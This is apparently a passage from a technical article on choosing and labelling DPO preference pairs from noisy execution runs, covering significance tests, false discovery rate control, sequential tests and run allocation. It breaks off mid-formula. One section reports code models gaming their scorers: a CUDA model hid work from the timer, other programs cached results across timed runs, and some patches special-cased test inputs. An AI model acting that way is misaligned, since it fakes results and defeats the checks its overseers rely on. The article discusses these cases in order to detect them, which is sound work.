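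The minimum gap can be applied loosely, by requiring the observed gap to reach it (as in step 4 above), or strictly, by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie beyond it. If A passes 70 of 100 runs and B passes 50, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.006, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 33 points. With a minimum of 10 points, this pair is labeled under the loose rule but left undecided under the strict one. The loose rule is enough if the developer mainly wants to avoid reversed labels. It doesn't guarantee that the true gap reaches the minimum, since a pair whose true gap is exactly 10 points will show a larger one about half the time.

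### Rules that developers use

Projects that build DPO pairs from execution tend to use simpler rules than these, and projects that compare a gap with its noise tend to be selecting something other than DPO pairs. None of the projects below trained DPO models both with and without a formal test on each pair, so the argument for testing relies on the arithmetic above.

Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Optimise*, designed an early rule for building preference pairs from runtimes. They sampled 100 programs for each of 384 training problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and ran each program 50 times. They accepted a program's timing if its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was at most 0.1. Otherwise, they repeated the 50 runs, up to 1,000 times. They did all this in five separate processes and averaged the results. At the start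 of each pass through the data, they drew a new random pair of programs for each problem and labelled the faster one as chosen.

The resulting models wrote faster code, with the best DPO versions cutting runtimes by up to 6% on other MBPP problems and by up to 3% on HumanEval, a separate set of problems. Some of the gain came from leaving out extras such as test cases and unnecessary function calls, and the programs were up to 48% shorter. Labels assigned without a significance test were evidently good enough to learn from, though the experiment can't show how much better labels assigned with one would have been.

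The rule checks that each program's timing is stable, but it doesn't compare the gap between two programs with the noise. Programs that average 100 and 101 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds have a coefficient of variation of about 0.05, so both pass easily. If each average comes from 50 runs, the standard error of the gap is 5 × √(2/50) = 1 millisecond. The gap is therefore one standard error, and two equally fast programs would show a gap at least that large about 32% of the time.

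With five repetitions, the standard error falls to 0.45 milliseconds if all 250 timings of each program are independent. The gap is then 2.2 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.025. But timings from one process often share an offset, for example because of where the program is placed in memory. If that offset has a standard deviation of just 1 millisecond, the gap shrinks to 1.3 standard errors. Gee and colleagues measured much steadier timings than their limit required, with average coefficients between 0.007 and 0.014, so many small gaps in their data were probably real.

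Under this rule, a program that never produced a stable timing also counted as failed, even if its output was right. The paper calls this unlikely, but any such program could become the "rejected" one in a pair of passing and failing programs.

Yu and Lyu tightened the limit to 0.01 for their pairs of efficient and inefficient programs. This greatly reduces the noise but adds no comparison between the two programs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, dropped pairs whose ranking scores were identical or too close, which sets a minimum difference without testing whether the difference is significant. A fixed minimum doesn't account for how much the scores vary, so it is too strict for steady candidates and too lax for noisy ones.

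#### Rules based on standard deviations

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi et al., 2026) collected real changes that made software libraries faster and kept a change only if the improvement was larger than two standard deviations of the measurement. The paper uses this rule to select benchmark tasks, not to label DPO pairs, but it would be easy to apply to them.

Requiring a gap of two standard deviations is a strict test because a standard deviation is much larger than a standard error. If each version of a program has 50 timings, that gap is ten standard errors of the difference between their means. The standard deviation also stays about the same as the number of runs grows, so the rule effectively sets a minimum difference relative to the noise, and extra runs don't make ever smaller gaps pass.

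*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation, to build DPO data from written standards such as "cite primary sources". For each standard, a language model wrote user requests to which the standard might apply, and other models gave 20 responses to each request. One judge model scored how well each response met the standard, and another scored its overall quality without seeing the standard. A request was kept if the responses that met the standard had better overall scores than those that violated it, by a *d* between 0.5 and 2. The method then formed pairs from the remaining requests, using further rules on the scores of the two responses.

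The gate therefore selects requests, and a later step labels the pairs. Its standard deviation, like the one Xiao and colleagues used, measures the spread among different responses, not the noise between runs of one candidate.

A *d* of 0.5 also doesn't establish significance, since with ten responses in each group it corresponds to a *t* of only 1.1. If meeting the standard made no difference and the scores were roughly normal, about 14% of requests would still pass the gate. With two responses in each group, the minimum the method allows, about 24% would pass.

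The gate seemed to help. Experiments removed the method's parts one after another, with the gate last. Removing it lowered an instruction-following score from 31.33 to 28.67 and a legal-task score from 46.65 to 46.21. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the legal difference in particular may be noise.

The upper limit of 2 is a poor fit for execution scores. Wang and colleagues added it because a very large *d* can mean that the responses differ trivially, or that a few coarse scores happened to coincide. When the scores are precise timings, a very large *d* usually means a reliable difference. *SWE-FFICIENCY* keeps only the changes above 2, the range this gate rejects.

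#### A paired screen for agents

EverMind AI's *Raven* (2026) improves an agent's *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control rules around its language model. To screen a new harness, the system runs it three times on each task in a random set and averages the three scores. It then subtracts the current harness's average on the same task to get one difference per task. The new harness passes if the average difference is positive and at least 1.96 times its standard error.

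*Raven* states that this is not an exact 5% test. The 1.96 cutoff is right for a normal distribution, but with few tasks the noise estimate is uncertain, and the t distribution requires a higher cutoff. With five tasks, a harness would pass against an equally good one about 6% of the time, rather than the 2.5% expected under a normal distribution. If the differences are all identical, the standard error is zero, so the harness passes if the shared difference is positive, and the log records the special case. Identical differences could be fairly common on pass-or-fail tasks with few attempts.

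The screen also has a bias in the other direction, against new harnesses. The current harness is kept because it had the best recorded score, and the screen reuses that score instead of running the harness again. The score is probably too high because of the winner's curse, which makes it harder for a new harness to beat.

These rules give different results even on simple cases. The table below applies each one to two programs that average 100 and 101 milliseconds over 50 timings, first with noisy timings and then with very steady ones.

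| Rule | What it selects | Standard deviation 5 ms | Standard deviation 0.4 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gee and colleagues: variation at most 0.1 | DPO pairs | Accepts | Accepts |
| Yu and Lyu: variation below 0.01 | DPO pairs | Discards both programs | Accepts |
| Wang and colleagues: *d* from 0.5 to 2 | Requests for DPO pairs | Rejects (*d* = 0.2) | Rejects (*d* = 2.5) |
| Ma and colleagues: gap above 2 standard deviations | Benchmark tasks | Rejects | Accepts |
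| *Raven*: gap of at least 1.96 standard errors | Agent harnesses | Rejects (1.0) | Accepts (12.5) |

None of the rules rejects the steady pair on the grounds that a 1% speedup is too small to matter. A developer who wants to exclude such pairs has to add a minimum speedup, in milliseconds or per cent.

#### A test on every pair

The closest example to the full procedure comes from mathematics. In *From Outcomes to Strategies*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which high-level plan for a problem is most likely to lead to a correct answer. For each of 32,000 problems, a model wrote eight plans and tried to carry out each one 24 times, for a total of about six million runs. Each plan is a candidate in the sense used here, and its 24 runs give an estimate of its pass rate.

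Their Bayesian rule initially treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each plan, then updates these probabilities with the 24 results. It keeps the pair if the probability that one plan has the higher pass rate is then at least 90%. This figure is easier to interpret than a p-value because, if the starting assumption is reasonable, it is the probability that the label is right. The rule kept 53,464 pairs, and a language model then discarded those whose labels it classified as unreasonable, leaving 48,413.

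For plans with the pass rates of A and B, the rule would label about 54% of pairs correctly and 0.3% backwards. It is much more permissive than the usual threshold. Because either plan can win, it behaves roughly like a two-sided test at 0.20. If two plans both pass 60% of their runs, the rule would still label one as better about 18% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, not for DPO. Leaving out all the pairs built from execution runs lowered the final model's average accuracy from 60.24% to 59.69%. That comparison removes the pairs as well as the significance test, so it can't show what the 90% rule contributed. The rule would work just as well for DPO pairs, because it uses only the number of passes for each candidate.

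## How many pairs that pass the test are still wrong?

When a developer keeps only pairs with a p-value of 0.05 or less, the share that are spurious is often several times higher than 5%. The 5% is the share of pairs with equal candidates that will pass by luck. How much of the training set these pairs make up also depends on how many pairs have a real difference and how many of those the test detects.

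Suppose a developer tests 10,000 pairs, and the candidates truly differ in 2,000 of them. Of the 8,000 equal pairs, 5%, or 400, pass by luck. If the test has 50% power, 1,000 of the real differences pass as well. The training set then has 1,400 pairs, and 400 of them, or 29%, are spurious. With 80% power, 1,600 real differences pass and the spurious share falls to 20%. In general,

$$
\text{spurious share} \approx \frac{\pi_0\,\alpha}{\pi_0\,\alpha + (1-\pi_0)\times \text{power}},
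$$

where π₀ is the share of tested pairs whose candidates are equal and α is the threshold. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the *false discovery rate*.

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) does the same calculation for drug trials with 80% power. If 10% of the drugs work, 36% of the "significant" results are false, but if half of the drugs work, only 6% are. For preference pairs, a model whose eight answers are nearly the same program will therefore produce a training set with a larger share of wrong pairs than a model with varied answers, even under the same test.

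Low power makes a larger share of the training set spurious than the 50% example suggests. Suppose each real difference is like that between candidates A and B (pass rates of 70% and 50%), equal candidates all have a pass rate of 60%, and each candidate gets ten runs. Fisher's test is so conservative with ten runs that only about 1.3% of the equal pairs pass it, which is roughly 100 pairs. But only about 5% of the real differences pass it, which is also roughly 100 pairs, so nearly half of the training set is spurious.

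Pairs that barely pass are the least reliable. In Colquhoun's simulations with about 80% power, 26% of the results with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 were false when half of the tested effects were real, and 76% were false when a tenth of the effects were real. If a fifth of the pairs have a real difference, as in the 10,000 pairs, the simulations imply 59%. Colquhoun recommends a threshold of 0.001. That would let through about 8 of the 8,000 equal pairs, but if the power was 50% at the 0.05 threshold, it would also cut the number of real differences that pass from 1,000 to about 180.

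The developer doesn't know π₀, but can estimate it from the p-values. When two candidates are equal, every p-value is equally likely, so half of the equal pairs should have a p-value above 0.5, while few pairs with a real difference will. In the example with 50% power, about 4,190 pairs would have p-values that high. Doubling that gives an estimate of 8,380 equal pairs, slightly more than the true 8,000. The estimate will be too high if the runs are pass-or-fail and there are few of them, because p-values from Fisher's test then bunch up near 1.

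### Choosing the threshold from the data

Rather than fix a threshold and accept whatever share of errors results, a developer can fix the share and let the data determine the threshold. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced the usual way to do this:

1. Choose *q*, the largest acceptable false discovery rate.
2. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
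3. Give the p-value at rank *i* a limit of *i* × *q*/*m*.
4. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
5. Keep the pair at that rank and every pair above it in the list.

Here is the procedure on ten made-up p-values with *q* = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? | Keep the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
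| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.050 | No | No |

The pair at rank 3 has a p-value above its own limit but is still kept because the p-value at rank 4 is within its limit. The ordinary 0.05 threshold would have kept six pairs.

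The limits work because, if a developer keeps every pair with a p-value up to *t*, at most about *m* × *t* of them should be there by luck alone. With *t* = 0.019, that is 0.19 false pairs among the four kept, or just under 5%. With *t* = 0.042, it is 0.42 among six, or 7%, which is too many. The procedure picks the largest threshold for which this estimated share stays within *q*. The textbook chapter *Multiple testing* (2026) restates the theorem that the false discovery rate is then at most π₀ × *q* if the p-values of the equal pairs are independent. For the 10,000 pairs and *q* = 0.05, that bound is 4%.

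An older approach, the Bonferroni correction, limits the probability of even one error. It divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 10,000 pairs each p-value must be 0.000005 or less. The table below gives the approximate number of pairs each rule keeps, assuming normal noise, independent tests and real differences that are all the same size.

| Rule | Real, 50% power | Spurious, 50% power | Real, 80% power | Spurious, 80% power |
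|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value at most 0.05 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, *q* = 0.10 | 350 | 30 | 1,270 | 110 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, *q* = 0.05 | 175 | 7 | 1,010 | 42 |
| Bonferroni | 9 | fewer than 1 | 78 | fewer than 1 |

(The power in each column is for the 0.05 threshold.)

A training set doesn't need the guarantee of no errors that makes sense when a single error would ruin the conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg called such a guarantee "unnecessarily stringent" when a small proportion of errors would leave the overall conclusion intact. DPO averages over thousands of pairs, and there is some evidence that it tolerates a few wrong ones. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) describes experiments with deliberately corrupted labels. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points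 of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Nine clean pairs are probably much less useful than 380 pairs that include 30 wrong ones, so a *q* of 0.10 seems a more sensible starting point than a very strict one.

The procedure also needs enough runs per candidate to produce small p-values. With four runs per candidate, the lowest p-value a permutation test can give is 0.029. For 10,000 pairs and *q* = 0.05, the limit reaches that value only at rank 5,715, so the developer gets no pairs unless at least 5,715 of them separate perfectly.

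### When pairs share a candidate

The guarantee above assumes independent tests, but the tests on the 28 pairs from a pool of eight candidates are not independent, because each candidate appears in seven pairs. When one lucky candidate wins all seven of its pairs, the same luck lowers all seven p-values.

If the eight candidates are equally good and the noise is normal with known variance, testing all 28 pairs at the 0.05 level produces 1.4 false pairs on average, the same as 28 independent tests would. But the false pairs are concentrated in some pools of candidates. About 49% of pools produce none, compared with 24% if the tests were independent, and the rest produce about 2.7 each. This clustering barely changes the average error rate over many prompts, but on some prompts DPO trains on several false pairs that involve the same candidate.

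Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works under a kind of positive dependence, in which one high test statistic makes the others more likely to be high. Comparisons of all pairs in a pool don't meet this condition. If A has a lucky run, A beats B more easily, but C beats A less easily. For such cases they offer a correction that holds under any dependence, which is to divide *q* by

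$$
1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1m .
$$

For 10,000 pairs the divisor is about 9.8, so a *q* of 0.05 becomes 0.005. At 80% power, the corrected procedure would keep about 340 pairs from the example, down from about 1,050. At 50% power it would keep about 8, which is no better than Bonferroni. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (Fithian and Lei, 2020) presents a procedure that always does at least as well as this correction, provided the dependence is at least partly known. The dependence between preference pairs is largely known, because the developer knows which pairs share a candidate.

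Most developers probably don't need the correction. Liu, Leung and Shao (2017), in *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the ordinary procedure controls the error rate for all-pairs comparisons when there are many candidates with many runs each and at least one difference is large. Their theorem covers a single big pool, whereas a preference dataset has thousands of small ones. But pools for different prompts share no candidates, so good and bad luck should largely average out across them. This argument is theoretical, and it fails if something else links the pools, such as a server slowdown that affects many of them at once.

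To average out across prompts, a developer has to apply the procedure once to the whole dataset. Benjamini and Yekutieli point out that controlling the rate separately within several groups also controls it overall, but only if the groups are large and none consists entirely of equal pairs. A developer could therefore treat timing tasks and agent tasks as two groups. Treating each prompt as its own group would be a mistake, because a pool of eight equal candidates is too small and contains only equal pairs.

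A simpler remedy is to limit how many pairs each candidate can appear in. If the developer randomly splits the eight candidates into four pairs before any runs, no two pairs share a candidate, so the tests are independent. This loses 24 of the 28 comparisons, though many of those were partly redundant.

The developer has to choose those pairs without looking at the scores. Keeping only the most significant of the 28 pairs also limits each candidate to one pair, but a pool of eight equally good candidates would then yield a false pair 51% of the time. Tukey's range test, a classical method for comparing several averages at once, corrects for this selection. With eight equally noisy candidates and many runs, the top scorer counts as better than the bottom one only if the gap between them is at least 3.03 standard errors, instead of 1.96.

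### Inflated gaps and fresh runs

When a pair with a real difference passes, its measured gap is usually too large, because a pair is more likely to pass when luck has widened its gap. In Colquhoun's simulations, results that passed overstated the true difference by a factor of 1.14 at 78% power, 1.4 at 46% and 1.8 at 22%. Candidates A and B are a more extreme case. With ten runs each, Fisher's test needs a lead of at least five successful runs, so their true gap of 20 points can pass only when the measured gap is at least 50 points.

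Ordinary DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so an inflated gap does no direct harm. It matters if the developer requires a minimum gap, since many pairs will meet it by luck, or uses a version of DPO that sets larger margins for larger gaps, as Amini and colleagues do.

Choosing pairs on one set of runs and labeling them on fresh ones fixes this. The luck that got a pair selected doesn't carry over, so the average gap in the fresh runs is correct. The highest-versus-lowest rule needs fresh runs for the same reason.

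What the fresh runs do for the labels depends on how the developer uses them. Take the 1,400 pairs that passed at 50% power, and give every candidate the same number of runs again:

- If the fresh leader simply becomes the chosen candidate, the 400 equal pairs remain, and about 25 of the 1,000 real differences now have the wrong order. The gaps are honest but the labels are slightly worse.
- If the developer keeps only pairs with the same leader both times, about 975 real differences and 200 equal pairs remain, so 17% are spurious.
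- If the fresh runs must also pass the test, with the same leader, about 500 real differences and 10 equal pairs remain, so 2% are spurious.

The third option loses half of the real differences, but it re-runs only the 14% of pairs that passed the first time. Filtering on the fresh runs also slightly inflates the gaps measured in them, so a developer who needs accurate gaps for the surviving pairs would need a third set of runs.

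### Equal candidates and reversed pairs

All 400 spurious pairs in the example compare equally good candidates. Pairs that rank a worse candidate higher are almost absent. At 50% power, the worse candidate is truly 1.96 standard errors behind, so it would have to come out 1.96 ahead for the pair to pass the test with the wrong ranking. The chance of that is about 1 in 23,000.

In practice, two different programs rarely have exactly the same average. Liu, Leung and Shao discuss an older view that no two averages are ever equal, so the only possible mistake is putting a pair in the wrong order. When the difference is tiny, a pair that passes the test is in the wrong order about half the time. On this view, about 200 of the 1,400 pairs (14%) are reversed, but their differences are too small to matter.

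A reversed pair with a substantial gap between its candidates does more harm than a pair of equally good candidates. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so if 20 of 100 pairs about the same lesson are reversed, they cancel 20 correct ones and leave the net effect of 60 correct pairs. If the 20 pairs are instead between equally good candidates, their labels are random and mostly cancel each other, which leaves the net effect of about 80 correct pairs. Preferring the worse candidate also lowers the expected score by the gap between the two, which is almost zero for near-equals.

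In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) generated 32 translations of each sentence, scored them automatically, and formed one pair from the best and worst and another from the two closest scores. Adding the close pairs to training made the translations worse at almost every distance from the reference model, and it kept the model closer to the reference. The second effect is expected in theory, because if each candidate in a pair truly wins half the time, the ideal model keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. Pairs of equally good candidates therefore mostly keep the model near the reference, whereas reversed pairs train it to prefer the worse candidate.

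Such pairs can still do harm. When labels in the corrupted-label experiments were completely random, training made the model slightly worse. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) therefore treats the two errors differently. It reverses the update for pairs it classifies as flipped, but pulls the margin towards zero for ties.

### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

The errors so far have come from luck, and more runs reduce them. But some candidates score better than they deserve on every run, because they exploit a fault in the test or suit a bias in the grader. Suppose such a candidate passes 20 runs out of 20 and one without this advantage passes 12. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.003, and more runs would lower it further. The scores do differ, but Fisher's test can't detect that they measure the wrong thing.

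In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors, and the model found a way to move work to where the timer didn't count it. Of 250 generated programs, 82 used this loophole, and the apparent speedup was 18-fold although the computation was no faster. Any significance test would have passed those programs easily. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of code, describes programs that exploited repeated timing, for instance by saving a result and returning it on later runs. Extra runs make the average for these programs look even better.

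Faulty tests have the same effect on patches. SWE-agent-LM-32B is a coding model trained on 5,016 recorded attempts that had all passed their tasks' tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case that the task description mentions. Many of the differences were harmless, such as the order of the output, and a language model that reviewed them judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. Combining two models' reviews gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%, though no person checked the verdicts. Some of the wrong patches checked for the test's own inputs and handled only those.

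Stricter statistics can make this problem worse. Suppose that 50 of the 8,000 equal pairs in the example contain a candidate that exploits the scoring and wins every time. At 50% power and a 0.05 threshold, these 50 pairs make up about 3% of the training set. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with *q* = 0.05 removes most of the other pairs, real and spurious, but keeps all 50, so their share rises to 18%. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, warned that the findings of a whole scientific field may often be "simply accurate measures of the prevailing bias". A heavily filtered preference dataset could likewise end up measuring bias in the scoring.

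Hard tasks are the most likely to produce wrong pairs. *Kevin* (2025), another project on code for graphics processors, notes that when a model can't solve a task, the programs that cheat are likely to be the only ones with a positive reward. If seven honest attempts in a pool of eight fail and the eighth program passes by cheating, the cheating program is the chosen one in every pair that has a winner.

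Finding these errors requires a different measurement rather than more runs of the same one. A developer can run both candidates on inputs the model has never seen, time them with a second method, or compare their behaviour with a trusted solution. The pairs with the lowest p-values and the largest gaps are a good place to start reading, because exploits are concentrated there. Rajan used language models to write extra tests and found that 61.9% of them failed on the correct fix, so a known good solution should pass any new test before the test is used. With this check, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the same training data.

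A grader that has passed such a check may need another later. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that as a model stops making a certain mistake, developers can no longer use its new outputs to test whether the grader catches that mistake, so they should keep old failures for this purpose.

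## How should a fixed number of runs be spent?

Using more runs to confirm one pair leaves fewer for new pairs. Researchers who collect labels from people face the same choice. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) works with a budget of 12,000 annotations, enough to label 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times with a majority vote.

Suppose a developer has 12,000 runs, and every pair resembles candidates A and B, with pass rates of 70% and 50%. The expected labels are roughly these:

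| Runs per candidate | Pairs | Correct | Reversed | Ties | Correct minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 2,100 | 900 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,090 | 345 | 565 | 745 |
| 10 | 600 | 456 | 73 | 71 | 383 |
| 90 | 66 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

### Many pairs or many runs

Single runs give the highest flip rate in the table but also the largest surplus of correct labels over reversed ones. Extra runs improve each label slowly, while doubling the runs per pair halves the number of pairs. If the pairs all train the same behavior, the correct labels outweigh the reversed ones in every row, and 3,000 labelled prompts cover far more settings than 66 do.

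Work on image recognition gives this argument some support. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) proved that labelling many examples once beats labelling fewer examples repeatedly, provided that the workers' accuracy is above a threshold. Their experiments showed the same, as long as new unlabelled images cost almost nothing. But their method trains a model, estimates each worker's reliability from how often that worker disagrees with the model, and then retrains with the labels weighted accordingly. Ordinary DPO makes no such correction. The correction also only works if each worker labels many examples. The nearest equivalent to such a worker in execution would be a server or grader that scores thousands of candidates.

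An earlier study is closer to ordinary DPO because its models treated the labels as correct. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) added artificial errors to 12 datasets and trained decision trees on the results. They found that repeating labels can help more than labeling new examples, even when the new examples themselves are free. Once a model's accuracy has levelled off, another noisy example adds little, but cleaner labels can still raise accuracy. The benefit also depends on how accurate each label is to begin with. Using three votes instead of one raises a label's accuracy from 70% to 78%, which visibly improved the trees, whereas a label that is already 90% accurate gains little from more than three votes.

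Later results are mixed. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) compared the options on object detection (drawing boxes around things in an image) under a fixed budget. On TexBiG, a dataset of document pages, repeated labels were worthwhile only with training methods designed to learn from several annotators. None of these studies used DPO, so how far they apply to preference pairs is a matter of judgement.

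The argument for running each candidate only once fails in three situations. The first is when the candidates are nearly equal, which makes the labels close to random. On the mushroom dataset in Sheng and colleagues, no amount of data helped when labels were right only half the time. The second is when each pair teaches something different, so other pairs can't correct a wrong label. The third is when a risky candidate often wins despite having a lower expected score, which only more runs per candidate can correct.

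Cost is the most common reason to repeat. A new pair may need a prompt, a test suite, a container and two generated candidates before anything runs. Let *g* be the cost of preparing a pair and *c* the cost of running both candidates once. Let *v* be the variance of the true leads across pairs, and *w* the variance of a one-run score difference around its true value. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the average lead of one kind of candidate over another as precisely as possible. With *n* runs per candidate, the variance of that estimate is proportional to (*v* + *w*/*n*)(*g* + *nc*), which is smallest at

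$$
n = \sqrt{\frac{g}{c}\cdot\frac{w}{v}} .
$$

For pairs like A and B, *w* is 0.46. If true leads vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, *v* is 0.04. The best *n* is then 3 or 4 when preparing a pair takes as much work as running both candidates once. It is about 11 when preparation takes ten times as much work, and 1 when preparation takes none. These values of *n* are a rough guide because DPO uses only the order of the scores.

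Reusing each candidate's score in several comparisons yields more pairs from the same number of runs. Eight candidates with one run each yield up to 28 comparisons from eight runs, while 28 separate pairs would need 56. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) calculate that scoring eight candidates directly takes about 24 times fewer observations than recovering their order from yes-or-no comparisons. Their theorem assumes that scores are observed without error. The reduction is smaller when runs are noisy, because one misleading run affects every comparison that includes that candidate.

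### Stopping when the answer is clear

Using the same number of runs for every pair wastes runs on easy pairs. If one candidate wins the first dozen comparisons, the next 60 will rarely change the label. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, lets the developer check the results after each run and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose A led B in a first set of runs, and the developer wants to check that lead with fresh ones. The developer runs both candidates in rounds, one run each, and ignores the rounds in which both pass or both fail. If the candidates are equal, A wins half of the remaining, decisive rounds. If their pass rates are 70% and 50%, A wins 70% of them. After A has won *a* decisive rounds and B has won *b*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is

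$$
\Lambda = a\log\frac{0.7}{0.5} + b\log\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.34a - 0.51b .
$$

For a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the developer keeps the label once Λ reaches log(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and gives up on the pair once Λ falls to log(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. Nine straight wins for A are enough to keep the label, and four straight losses are enough to give up on the pair.

A fixed test of the same one-sided question with the same error rates needs about 71 runs per candidate every time. Wald's approximations, which slightly understate the cost, give these averages for the sequential test:

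| True pass rates of A and B | Average runs per candidate |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 46 |
| 60% and 60% | 32 |
| 50% and 70% | 12 |

If four-fifths of the pairs are equal and the rest resemble A and B, the average is about 35 runs per pair, half as many as with a fixed allocation. Most of the reduction comes from abandoning equal pairs early.

#### Why an ordinary p-value doesn't allow this

Recomputing a p-value after each batch to get the same saving, and stopping when it drops below 0.05, raises the chance of a false positive above 5%, because the threshold limits that chance for only one look. Each further look is another chance for noise to push the p-value below 0.05, and stopping there rules out later runs that might have raised it again. With normal noise and equal batches, 14% of pairs of equally good candidates will reach *p* < 0.05 at some point in five looks, 19% in ten and 25%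 in twenty. With no limit on the number of runs, every such pair eventually will.

The sequential test avoids this because its boundary limits the chance of error across all the looks together. When the candidates are equal, each decisive round multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, so its expected value stays at 1. Like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one pound, the ratio has at most a 1 in 16 chance of ever reaching 16, the upper boundary before taking logarithms. The lower boundary stops many tests early, which reduces that chance to about 5%.

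Stopping early still inflates the measured gap, just as filtering on a p-value does.

#### What AgentAssay saved

AgentAssay, a tool that checks whether a change has made an agent worse, uses Wald's test to decide whether a single agent still passes at a required rate or has fallen below it by some margin. By Wald's formulas, distinguishing a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, with error rates of 5% and 10%, takes about 54 runs on average, whichever rate is true. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100.

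In experiments with four language models, Bhardwaj reports a larger saving, from 100 runs to 22. But every agent passed every run, so the test stopped after the same short streak of passes each time. The experiments show how few runs the test needs to confirm that an agent is very reliable. They could not show whether the test detects a real drop in the pass rate, because no drop occurred.

Bhardwaj also compared "fingerprints" of the agents' behaviour, such as the number of tokens and the pattern of steps, and detected 86% of the behavioural changes from about 20 runs. This is less useful for preference pairs, because two candidates can behave very differently and be equally good.

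### Dropping clear losers

With a pool of candidates, a developer can also move runs from weak candidates to strong ones, a method known as *racing*. An even split of 80 runs among eight candidates gives each one ten. In a race, all eight could get three runs each, the best four another seven each, and the best two another 14 each. This also uses 80 runs, but the final two get 24 each.

Racing is designed to find the best candidate, but DPO also needs a rejected one. The two finalists are usually close in quality, so the pair with the most evidence may be the least useful for training. A candidate eliminated early is often a better choice for the rejected side. Its three bad runs may have been bad luck, so it should get a few fresh runs before it enters the training set.

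A *duelling bandit* is a more flexible version of racing that works from head-to-head results. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, used one to search for good prompts with a language model as the judge. Each round has four steps:

1. For every two prompts, the system draws a plausible win rate at random from the range that their record so far supports.
2. Among the prompts that could still be the strongest, it picks the one that beats the most others under these draws.
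3. It picks an opponent that the first prompt has not yet clearly beaten.
4. The judge compares the two prompts' outputs on several inputs, and the system updates their record.

At intervals, the system also discards the ten prompts with the weakest records and replaces them with variants of the leaders.

Wu and colleagues tested this against randomly chosen duels on four kinds of question, scoring the leading prompt's answers from 1 to 5. After 15 rounds, the bandit's leading prompt scored 0.04 to 0.13 points higher than the one from random duels. On two of the four kinds of question, the bandit did at least as well after five rounds as random duels did after 15, with a third of the comparisons. On the other two, it scored slightly lower after five rounds than random duels did after 15.

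Such methods can still waste runs on near-ties. Sheng and colleagues recommend collecting extra labels for examples whose existing labels conflict, which makes sense when every example has a right answer that matters. For preference pairs, persistent conflict often means that the candidates are almost equal and the pair isn't worth resolving. Wu and colleagues suspect that some rival bandit methods did worse in their tests because they used too many trials on near-ties.

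Allocating runs carefully doesn't correct for a bad judge either. On one geometry task, the judge picked the right answer only 59% of the time when two prompts disagreed, and the search's chosen prompt stayed around sixth to eighth best out of 20. With a perfect judge, the same search found the best prompt by the fourth round. Head-to-head records also favour candidates that win often, even when their average score is lower, so a developer who wants the highest expected score should race candidates on average score.

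### Giving both candidates the same luck

Besides changing how many runs each candidate gets, a developer can make each run more informative. *Common random numbers*, a technique from simulation, gives both candidates the same random conditions, such as the same tool failures, so that shared luck cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. Alternating timed runs of two programs on the same machine works similarly.

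Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, works out how much this helps. Let ω be the *schedule*, meaning everything random in the environment: which tool calls fail, which data is out of date, and whether the grader makes a mistake. The variance of a score *S* then has two parts,

$$
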